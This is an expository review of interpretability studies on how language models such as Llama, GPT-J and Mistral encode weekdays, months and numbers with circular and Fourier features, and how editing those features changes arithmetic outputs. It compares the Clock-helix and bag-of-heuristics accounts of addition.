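A gradual shift from one day to the next can also occur when the model has only a label for each day and nothing meaningful in between, because language models turn logits into probabilities with a smooth function. Suppose Monday's logit starts 4 above Tuesday's and the difference changes evenly until Tuesday's is 4 above Monday's. Counting only those two days, Tuesday's probability is 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint and 88% at three quarters.

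### Steps in the early layers

At layer 28, there is little computation left between the edit and the output. When *Spokes, not a Ring* moved the activation around the ring at layer 2, the smooth change became a series of steps, with the output hardly changing near each day and changing quickly in between. The same happened with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and with the calendar questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. On the calendar questions, moving the starting day onto another day's average gave the correct new answer about 70% of the time through layer 14, but this rate does not isolate the effect of the circle.

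The researchers also measured how much a tiny push at layer 2 changes the activation at layer 28. In Llama, a push along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were much smaller, at 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01 respectively. The regions where a push has little effect extend beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which fits the wedges that Engels and colleagues inferred in Mistral. Part of the effect comes from the logits for the weekday names, but the seven-part pattern remained when the researchers masked them.

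The steps suggest that Llama treats a range of angles as the same day. Similar steps appear where there is no circle. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved activations in a straight line between unrelated prompts, such as ones ending "the street was very" and "the street was in". The output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper with training, while the output of untrained models changed almost evenly. Nothing meaningful lies between "very" and "in", so wedges with sharp boundaries can arise without a continuous variable.

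The steps don't rule out a continuous variable either. Llama could store a continuous angle early on and round it to a day later. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, the contrast between flat and steep stretches grows from layer to layer, which gradual rounding would also produce.

### Rounding before or after the sum

Reading the day from an angle, with boundaries between the days, is therefore consistent with both a continuous variable and a seven-way classifier. The hour test is evidence against one kind of continuous variable, the time of day, but it doesn't show what happens during addition to a position between two days.

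Researchers could test whether the model reads a continuous angle by checking whether fractions of a day add up. Haim and McNamee found that editing the word for the duration works too, so both inputs can be edited. Suppose one edit places the start three tenths of the way from Monday to Tuesday, and another places the duration three tenths of the way from "two" to "three". If the model adds first and then picks a day, the total is 2.6 days after Monday, and the nearest answer is Thursday. If it first recognises the inputs as "Monday" and "two", the answer stays Wednesday. The test needs both edits because either one alone gives 2.3, and the answer would be Wednesday under both accounts.

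The offsets would need calibration, because the boundaries may not lie exactly halfway between days. Each edit alone should also leave the output probabilities almost unchanged. Otherwise, a model that stored approximate probabilities for Monday and Tuesday as separate labels could also switch to Thursday. If the model answered Thursday under those conditions, that would be good evidence that it adds a continuous quantity, although that quantity could lie on a line instead of a circle.

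## What happens when one periodic component of a number is shifted or removed?

One circle is enough for weekdays, because seven points are far enough apart to keep the days distinct. Numbers need several circles, because a circle with a short period gives only a remainder, such as the last digit. A period-100 circle gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point, but 47 and 48 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would turn one into the other. On a period-2 circle, they are 180 degrees apart.

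Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* why models mix long and short periods. A model can hardly place the peak of a very long wave exactly on the right answer, but the long wave only needs to favour numbers near the answer, because the short waves then pick out one of them.

This makes numbers harder to edit than weekdays, because shifting one circle alone leaves stored values that no whole number fits.

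### A toy readout

To see what a model might answer in that case, suppose that it gives each candidate n the score

cos(2π(n − m₂)/2) + cos(2π(n − m₅)/5) + cos(2π(n − m₁₀)/10) + cos(2π(n − m₁₀₀)/100)

where m₂ is the value stored on the period-2 circle, m₅ the value on the period-5 circle, and so on. If all four circles store 47, then 47 scores 4 and wins. Now add 3 on the period-10 circle only, so that it stores 50 while the other three still store 47.

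| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.969 | 3.09 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.930 | 3.05 |
| 47 (original) | 1 | 1 | −0.309 | 1 | 2.69 |
| 50 (intended) | −1 | −0.809 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.17 |

The highest-scoring answer is 51, just ahead of 41. The intended answer, 50, scores poorly because it is even, while 47 is odd, and because it is almost opposite 47 on the period-5 circle. Numbers ending in 1 do better because they are odd and only one step from the stored value on both the period-5 and period-10 circles. Of these, 51 beats 41 because it is closer to 47 on the period-100 circle. Adding 3 to one component therefore raises the answer by 4, and comes close to lowering it by 6.

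If all four circles shift by 3, then 50 has the highest score, 4. The next highest are 40 and 60 with 3.81, while 49 and 51 score only 1.12.

Real readouts are more complicated than this toy example, which gives all four periods equal weight and uses pure cosines. Zhou and colleagues found some support for the general idea. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", the five largest waves in their model's final logits add up to a curve that peaks at 108, the right answer. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how single neurons in GPT-J raise and lower the logits of possible answers, they found periodic patterns too complicated for simple trigonometric functions to describe.

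The toy model also cannot distinguish 47 from 147, because all four periods divide 100. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports a similar problem in one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Copying the sum from a month question, such as 14, into an ordinary addition prompt raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and occasionally made 114 more likely than 14. The paper suggests that the model never needs to represent the hundreds when it works with months.

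### Adding five to one digit

Levy and Geva (2025) made an edit much like the one in the toy in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They treat a number as a set of digits, each with its own circle of ten positions, so 375 is a 3, a 7 and a 5 on three circles. The units circle is the familiar period-10 circle. The tens circle resembles a period-100 circle, but it puts 370 and 379 at the same point, while a period-100 circle puts them 32 degrees apart.

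They first checked that the digits could be read from the activations by fitting circular probes to 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and testing them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. With numbers written in base 5 instead of base 10, the rates were 67% and 72%, and no other base got above 16%. Reading the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions almost never worked, because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart.

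Llama has a single token for 375, while Mistral has one token per digit. In Mistral, the probe reads the last digit's token, so information about the earlier digits must have reached it through attention. Base-10 circles are not very surprising in a model that already receives numbers digit by digit, but they are more surprising in Llama, whose token for 375 does not separate the digits.

Levy and Geva made the edit only in Llama. Adding 5 on a circle of ten positions is a half turn, which flips the sign of both coordinates. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", flipped the signs of one digit's coordinates at layer 3, and checked whether that digit changed by 5 and the others stayed the same. For example, editing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They did this for every digit of every number from 0 to 999.

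They also multiplied the reversed component by 19, reasoning that if the model has several representations of the number, it will rely more on a larger one. They found by searching that 19 was about the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

| Digit edited | Exactly as predicted | Exact or close | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
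| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |

Levy and Geva count an answer as close if it misses the target by less than an error of one in the edited digit would. Strictly, this rules out near misses on the units digit, so they presumably also count errors of exactly one. The last column uses that reading to show how often a random number from 0 to 999 would be close. When they edit the hundreds digit, any answer within 100 of the target is close, so the 47% there is much less impressive than the 50% for units.

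The exact rates are far above the 0.1% expected from picking a number at random, and above the rate of under 1% that Levy and Geva got by moving the activation along a single linear direction for number size, so the digit circles do affect the answer. But most edits failed to produce the predicted number, even with the component at 19 times its normal size and a task that only requires the model to repeat a number.

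The toy example suggests one reason for the near misses. If all four circles store 375 and only the period-10 circle moves by 5, the intended last digit is 0, but 371 and 379 tie for first place because they keep the odd parity of 375. The intended digit wins only if the period-10 term has about seven times the weight of each of the others. This may be why amplification helps, but it cannot fully explain the near misses, since a factor of 19 should then have been more than enough. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information moves to later tokens before layer 3. Amplification could also cause failures itself, because it pushes the activation far outside its normal range.

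### Swapping the last digit in a successor head

Raising a digit can also be easier than lowering it. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "fifth" into "sixth". They found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters and examined one in Pythia-1.4B closely.

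They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that the model's first MLP produces for numbers and other ordered words. For a given number, the dictionary entry that mattered most to the head was usually shared with other numbers ending in the same digit. From these entries they took ten directions, f₀ to f₉, which they call "mod 10" features. The vectors for "2", "32" and "172" contain f₂, as do those for "February", "second" and "twelve".

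Their edit swaps one of these directions for another. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", they compute

v − k f₅ + k f₇

where v is the vector for "fifth" and k is the size of its component along f₅ (for months, they use twice that size). This is not a rotation, because they never fit the ten directions to a circle, but it changes the same information as moving a point on the period-10 circle. They then pass the result through the successor head and straight to the output logits. The edit succeeds if "eighth" gets the highest logit among the words of its kind.

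When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edit succeeded in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. When the new digit was smaller, the edit usually failed. In two thirds of the downward edits to the numbers 20 to 29, the result was ten too high. Similarly, trying to turn 35 into 33 tends to produce a number in the forties.

Gould and colleagues trace this to a bias in the head, which gives higher logits to numbers above its input than to numbers below it. The ten directions don't show this bias, so it must depend on other information about the number, which the edit leaves in place. Much as in the toy, the edit changes the last digit, and the output fits both the new digit and whatever the edit did not touch. Here the output is the next number up with the right last digit.

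Early evidence hints that these models number the months in base ten. November (month 11) and January (month 1) share a last digit, and f₁ behaves like November instead of January. A probe trained only on numerals also recovered the last digit of the position for 94 of 102 other items, including months, number words and Roman numerals. Friday, Saturday and Sunday were among its eight failures, and the ten directions could not steer weekdays or letters of the alphabet.

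These tests skip most of the model, so they show what one head would do with an edited vector but not what Pythia would output when given a question.

### Filtering out long or short periods

Removing a component avoids some of the problems of shifting it, because the remaining circles still represent the same number. In the toy model, the effect depends on which circle is removed. Without the period-100 term, all numbers with the same last digit tie, so errors should be multiples of ten. With only the period-100 term, 47 scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so errors should be small.

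Zhou and colleagues found both kinds of error in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it on questions about sums of two numbers up to 260, it got 99.7% of new questions right. They then removed groups of periodic components from the outputs of its attention layers, its MLPs, or both.

Each filter takes a layer's output, calculates how that output would directly change the logits for the numbers from 0 to 520, and splits the resulting curve into waves with periods of 520, 520/2, 520/3 and so on. It then replaces the output with the nearest vector that contributes none of the unwanted waves. The dividing line between long and short periods is 10.4, so the short-period group includes periods 10, 5 and 2. The filter misses information that later layers can use but that has no direct effect on the number logits.

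| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long-period components from the MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. Removing the short-period components from attention caused errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its last digit.

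The roles of attention and the MLPs are less distinct for short periods than for long ones. Filtering short periods out of attention lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points, and filtering them out of the MLPs lowers it by less than 2, but filtering them out of both lowers it by 73. The MLPs can evidently make up for much of what attention loses, so the first two figures understate how much the model depends on short periods.

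The short-period filter also removes several times as many directions as the long-period filter, which could be harmful in itself. The MLP results make this less of a concern, because removing the larger group of directions there does little harm, while removing the smaller group cuts accuracy to 36%.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues kept only one period at a time. With only period 2, the model's answer had the right parity 99.6% of the time. With only period 520, more than 96% of its answers were wrong, but they followed a bell curve around the correct one.

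A model can also lack short-period components from the start. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition without pretraining, it developed no clear short-period components. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its answers were never off by more than 2. In the smaller GPT-2, accuracy without pretraining was 54%, but it rose to 100% when Zhou and colleagues supplied the pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed. Those vectors contain more than periodic components, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the short periods.

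Much smaller networks give cleaner results. Riemenschneider and Frank (*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, 2026) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages, which use entirely different tokens for the same numbers. They studied 20 networks under each of five training conditions, all with at least 98% accuracy on new problems. For each language and task, they chose the five strongest frequencies in the MLP's activations that vary with the answer.

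When Riemenschneider and Frank kept only the average activation and the five frequencies, mean accuracy was between 94% and 100%, depending on the condition and task. When they removed only those five frequencies, accuracy fell by about 99 percentage points, to near chance. So the five frequencies together are sufficient and necessary for addition and subtraction in these networks. The researchers did not run the test on a third task, choosing the larger of two numbers, because its answer does not depend on a sum or a difference.

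The tests on these networks treat the five frequencies as a group, so they don't show what happens when a single period is removed. The frequencies also have a different role from the periods in ordinary numbers. Since 113 is prime, each frequency puts the 113 numbers at different points on its circle, so any single frequency could identify the answer if the network stored it precisely enough. Losing one should make every answer a little less certain. In ordinary numbers, each period up to 10 encodes only the remainder after division by that period, so losing one should lead to a particular kind of mistake.

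### Two neurons for odd and even

*Arithmetic in the Wild* tests this prediction for period 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that contribute to sums, and sorted them by period. Setting all 28 to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Two have period 2. One fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. The two neurons push the activation in opposite directions along nearly the same line.

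The researchers set these two neurons to zero at the final token of the month questions. Probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. When the answer was February, for example, January and March became more likely. Twelve is even, so a sum of 14 has the same parity as February's month number, 2, and an error in the sum's parity carries over to the month.

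The toy model shows the same pattern. With all four periods, the correct answer leads each of its immediate neighbours by 2.88. Removing period 2 cuts that lead to 0.88, while the lead over numbers two steps away stays at 2.51. The correct answer still scores highest, but among nearby numbers its immediate neighbours now have the closest scores. This fits the researchers' description of the edit as "blurring" the predictions.

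This is the most specific result of its kind, because the edit removes one period and the errors match that period. But the edit changes only two neurons in one layer. Other neurons and layers may also encode parity, so the size of the change does not measure how much Llama depends on period 2 overall.

### Why GPT-J is often wrong by ten

GPT-J makes similar errors without any edit. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, it got 19.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. A little over half of its wrong answers were numbers, and of these, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-J on sums of numbers up to 260, with four worked examples in the prompt, and found that 93% of its errors were multiples of ten.

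Llama 3 8B makes similar mistakes on harder sums. When Levy and Geva asked it to add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected the explanation that GPT-J's answers are sometimes 10 too low because it fails to carry, as when someone adds 27 and 35 and gets 52. Missed carries would make these errors more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but the researchers found no significant difference. A missed carry also would not explain the answers that are 10 too high.

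They think the problem arises later, when the model turns its representation of the sum into an answer. Across all the sums they tested, the strongest wave in GPT-J's final logits most often has a period of 10, so a number 10 above or below the right answer also gets a high logit. When they fitted a straight line to the logits for each sum, it nearly always sloped downwards. Smaller answers therefore tend to get slightly higher logits, which would explain why GPT-J is more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

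In the toy model, a slight preference for smaller numbers is enough to change the answer, because the correct answer, 50, scores only 0.19 higher than the numbers ten away. If each step down added 0.02 to a candidate's score, 40 would overtake 50, while 49 would still be far behind.

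## How much of addition does the number helix account for?

Shifting one circle gives an inconsistent representation of a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark moved all the circles together using the helix, their formula that combines several circles with a straight line. When they wrote the helix for a new number into GPT-J, it had about 86% of the effect on addition that the real activation had. This result concerns how GPT-J stores the numbers it is going to add. The evidence about how it adds them is weaker, and there is a rival account of the same neurons.

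### Nine functions for a hundred numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation for a number a at a given layer as

h(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) is a column of nine values:

- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix with nine columns, each a direction in activation space. Only eight of them contribute, because the other is multiplied by sin(2πa/2), which is zero for every whole number a.

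The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from peaks in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's activations after its first layer. The peak at 2 appears in an analysis of 360 numbers but vanishes with 361. The helix also includes a period of 100, partly because the spectrum was strong there and partly because people count in base ten. Peaks like these are weak evidence of how a model represents numbers. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10, but a linear probe recovered the last digit from its number vectors no better than chance.

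The line and the largest circle also carry some of the same information. For numbers from 0 to 99, the sine with period 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself, so dropping the line from the formula removes only some of the information the line carries.

To fit C, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduce the activations at each layer to 100 principal components, run a linear regression from B(a) to those components, and convert the result back to full size. For the first number in the sum, the reduction to 100 components loses nothing, so all the simplification happens in the regression. A token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so each layer has just 100 different vectors there, one per number, and 100 components can describe them exactly.

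### How much of the effect the helix restores

Suppose the clean prompt is 25 + 31 and the corrupted prompt is 60 + 31. Kantamneni and Tegmark run the corrupted prompt, replace the activation for 60 with the helix's value for 25, and measure how much the logit for 56 rises. They average over 100 such pairs.

They compare the helix with the real activation for 25, that activation's first nine principal components, the circles alone, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a. The table gives the results for GPT-J on addition and five other tasks, as percentages of the real activation's effect.

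| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 (86%) | 6.83 (82%) | 6.13 (74%) | 3.09 (37%) |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 (95%) | 6.52 (88%) | 6.16 (83%) | 2.93 (39%) |
| a // 5 (whole-number division) | 5.48 | 4.55 (83%) | 4.25 (78%) | 5.24 (96%) | 4.55 (83%) |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 (66%) | 4.85 (62%) | 6.65 (85%) | 4.84 (62%) |
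| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 (113%) | 1.12 (114%) | 1.00 (102%) | 0.88 (90%) |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 (68%) | 4.34 (65%) | 4.77 (71%) | 2.98 (44%) |

The percentages are rough because each figure is the best result at any layer, so a percentage may divide the helix's effect at one layer by the real activation's effect at another. They are also based on logits, so they don't show how often GPT-J answered 56.

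The comparison with principal components is the most informative one for addition. Nine principal components reproduce the 100 activation vectors with less error than any other nine directions can, including the helix's. The helix still has a larger effect on the answer, so it evidently keeps the variation that later layers use for addition and drops variation that they don't use.

The polynomial does badly on addition because a ninth-degree curve can't rise and fall every ten numbers, so it gives the rough size of a number but not its last digit. Adding along a straight line would have the same problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997. Adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

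The helix does worse than the principal components on three tasks: a // 5, a × 1.5 and solving x − a = 0 for x. On a // 5 it only ties with the polynomial, which makes sense because the answer depends mostly on the rough size of a. The result for x − a = 0 is more surprising, since the model only has to repeat a. Perhaps GPT-J copies the token using information unrelated to arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the number vectors probably contain further structure that other tasks use.

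### The controls

Because the helix formula has so many terms, Kantamneni and Tegmark checked for overfitting. They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and it still outperformed the principal components. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix lost its effect. A helix fitted to the second number, b, also worked.

These are all sufficiency tests. The necessity test removed the helix directions from the activation for *a* and left the rest in place. This damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The result is good evidence that GPT-J needs something in those directions, although the edit removes everything stored there, periodic or not. Removing nine other directions with similar variance would be a useful comparison.

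The last control, meant to check that the curve is continuous, is weaker than it sounds. They left out every number ending in 3, fitted a helix to the rest, and looked at where 3, 13 and so on up to 93 fell. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. But this helix had only the period-100 circle and the line, so the control didn't test the short periods. Leaving out every number ending in 3 would create a real gap in a period-10 circle, because those numbers all share one position on it. They also only projected the missing numbers onto the curve and didn't edit anything.

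### The proposed Clock in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock, in four steps:

1. The tokens for a and b each hold a helix.
2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

For the second step, they found that 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads together have 84% of the effect that all 448 have on the final token. They sorted the 20 by role. Eleven carry a and b, five write the sum more or less directly to the logits, and four do some of both. When they replaced each head's output with the helices for its role, the 20 heads kept nearly 80% of their effect.

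The MLPs account for most of the effect on the answer, and 11 of the 28 together produce 95% of the effect of all 28. To distinguish MLPs that build the helix for a + b from those that read the answer out of it, Kantamneni and Tegmark split each MLP's effect into a direct part, which goes straight to the logits, and an indirect part, which passes through later layers. The helix for a + b fits the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly well, and the effect of these MLPs is mostly indirect. From MLP 19 onwards, the fit gets worse and more of the effect is direct.

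They also looked at single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 of them, are enough to complete 80% of the prompts when the rest are fixed at their averages. For each one they modelled the preactivation, which is the neuron's input before its nonlinear function, as

N(a, b) = Σ c(t) · t + Σ c(T, t) · cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T)

where t runs over a, b and a + b, T runs over the same four periods, and the c's and d's are fitted sizes and offsets. Putting these fitted values into the model gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones. If that is 75% of the 80%, GPT-J would complete about 60% of the prompts with every important neuron replaced by a sum of waves. That is an impressive result for such a simple formula.

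The patching result still mostly shows what the neurons take as input. The helix for a + b is computed from the correct answer, so patching it in gives the model that answer. Any model that stores its answer in periodic form would respond to the patch, whether it normally computes the sum by adding angles or looks it up in a table.

### The step that is missing

One step of the Clock algorithm multiplies the two numbers' coordinates. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does this step with trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the computation.

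It isn't hard to see how an MLP could do it. Suppose one neuron receives cos wa + cos wb and squares it, while another squares sin wa + sin wb. Subtracting the second from the first gives

cos 2wa + cos 2wb + 2 cos w(a+b)

The Clock requires the last term. Other neurons can cancel the first two terms because each term depends on only one of the numbers. GPT-J's neurons don't compute exact squares, but any curved response includes some squaring.

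However, cos wa + cos wb is also twice the horizontal coordinate of the midpoint between a and b, and the Pizza method starts from this midpoint, so the same neurons could belong to either method. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the Pizza and acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together. One could tell the two apart by checking whether the correct answer's logit falls when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, as the plain Pizza predicts.

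The patching results are also inconclusive, because patching replaces the whole activation with the fitted value for an actual number, so all four circles and the line agree. A model that identified "25" from those coordinates and then looked up 25 + 31 would pass. A stricter test would rotate the circles, leave the rest of the token's activation unchanged, and count how often the model gives exactly the new sum. Rotating only one circle would be stricter still. If GPT-J adds each period separately, rotating the period-10 circle of a by three steps should shift the period-10 wave in the final logits by three steps and leave the other waves unchanged.

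The case is also weaker outside GPT-J. The helix for a works well in Llama 3.1 8B, but the helix for a + b has less effect at the final token than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. In the main text, Kantamneni and Tegmark call the answer helix "compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm". In the appendix, they say Llama likely uses modified algorithms, which seems the better reading of their results.

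### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a very different conclusion from some of the same models. It argues that Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J each do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. The bag is a large set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of some answers. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because many of these small increases add up.

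In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to sums in the 250s and raises the logits of 250 to 259. Another responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues sorted these rules into types, mainly ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers for each operation, and matched 91% of them to at least one rule.

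They then set neurons to zero to see whether the rules matter. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other questions fell less. They also chose neurons separately for each question, zeroing only those whose rules should apply to that question. This lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

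Much of the evidence that Nikankin and colleagues give for heuristics fits the helix just as well, though they regard Fourier features as "only a partial view" of how models add. To decide whether a neuron follows a rule such as "a ends in 3", they list the questions that fit the rule, take the same number of questions on which the neuron is most active, and require an overlap of about 60%. A neuron whose activity is a pure wave, cos(2π(a − 3)/10), is most active exactly when a ends in 3, so the overlap is 100% and the neuron counts as a heuristic. The knockout experiments have the same problem, because removing neurons whose waves peak when a ends in 3 should hurt those questions more than others, even if the neurons are all parts of one Clock.

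So the two accounts often describe the same neurons, one by the periodic signal they respond to and the other by the questions that activate them most. The accounts actually disagree on two points.

The first question is whether the helix omits anything important. Nikankin and colleagues list remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 among their rules. They dropped 12 and 14 because no neurons matched them, which implies that some neurons matched the others for at least one of the four operations. The helix has no such periods, and it has nothing like their rule for two identical numbers, which is useful for subtraction because the answer is always 0.

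The second question is whether the parts add up to a method that works for every sum. The GPT-J results are poor evidence on this because the two teams tested the model under very different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told the model to output only a number, and it got 80.5% of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 with no instruction, and it got 23% right. They analysed the correct answers, but in a range where GPT-J usually fails. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break in GPT-J's number vectors at 100, so a helix fitted below 100 may not carry over to larger numbers.

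Later papers are just as divided. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B as a general algorithm whose parallel parts are each ambiguous but together point to one answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) is more sceptical. Its probes tested whether the activation at the answer position contains the remainders of the two numbers and of their sum. Even with better access to the remainders, accuracy still collapsed as the numbers got longer. This is a good reason not to infer a general rule from tidy geometry. It doesn't count against the Clock within the range where a model adds well, because a model can have a sound method for short numbers and no way to represent long ones.

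### What later studies found

*Arithmetic in the Wild* partly reconciles the two accounts in Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 28 addition neurons in the model's layer 18 MLP looks like a heuristic on its own, since it responds to a repeating pattern of sums. But as a group they are far more orderly than a bag of heuristics. They form clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes to the circle of its own period. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP only reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 86%. Most of the new errors came when both numbers were large, so the paper suggests that the 28 leave out some neurons with long periods.

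Each of Llama's neurons also multiplies two separate readings of the activation. If one reading depended on a and the other on b, the result would be very close to the product that the Clock needs. About 17 of the 28 neurons work this way on calendar questions. But on ordinary addition, both readings depend on both numbers in all 28, so the multiplication step has still not been found for the task that the helix was meant to explain.

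Other researchers describe addition by digits instead of periods. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in three-digit sums. To test the units group, they ran 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced that group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The predicted answer is 573, the first answer with the last digit of the second. They counted how often the model switched to exactly the predicted answer:

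| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These are exact answers, so they are a harder test than a rise in one logit. But the sums in the table involve no carrying, which makes the digits easy to separate, and the groups are large, containing about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B on average. The results are compatible with circles, because a units group could contain the neurons for periods 2, 5 and 10. Baeumel and colleagues also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. Similarly, long periods would represent the rough size and short periods the last digit.

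In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) learned directions in the later layers of Llama 3 8B that change a digit of a sum, such as a tens digit of 2 into a 5, and required exact answers, such as 453 in place of 423. A direction learned from sums with one hundreds digit mostly failed on sums with another. A single helix does not predict this, because 423 and 723 are at the same point on a period-100 circle, so the same direction should work for both. The direction worked again once Yan had rotated it with a map fitted between the two sets of directions, while random rotations did not help. So in those layers the code for one digit depends on the next digit up, and the helix has no term for that. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix only to numbers up to 198, the largest sum in their data, while Yan's sums run from 200 to 999, so this is a limit on the formula more than a failed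 replication.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to measure how much of addition the circles account for. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts also swaps the answers. They then ranked the directions in that subspace by how closely they line up with the Fourier circles. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the top 11 of 16 directions produced about 84% of the effect of swapping the whole subspace. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, the top 11 of 22 produced only 23%. The other 11 produced 7%, and the full effect required swapping both halves together.

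The 84% is close to Kantamneni and Tegmark's 86%, but the 84% is a share of exact answers after an edit to the stored sum, while the 86% is a share of a logit gain after an edit to one of the numbers being added. The 84% also overstates the role of the circles, because the 11 directions in Llama must contain a lot besides them. These directions are only the best aligned of the 16, and their average squared cosine with the Fourier directions is 13%, which corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees.

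Juan and colleagues also steered along the Fourier directions, which is much closer to the test that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not run. The intended number became the top answer in 52% of cases in Llama, but in Gemma the rate was about 5%, near chance, at every layer and position they tried.

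## Does Llama turn the month circle, or add in base ten and convert?

The circles that help Llama 3.1 8B add plain numbers have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which match neither the 12 months of the year nor the 7 days of the week. So to find the month six months after August, Llama might move August's position half a turn around a 12-step circle to reach February. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14 with the machinery it already has for numbers, and convert 14 into February. Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues from Goodfire and several universities tested both accounts in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, and concluded that Llama adds and then converts.

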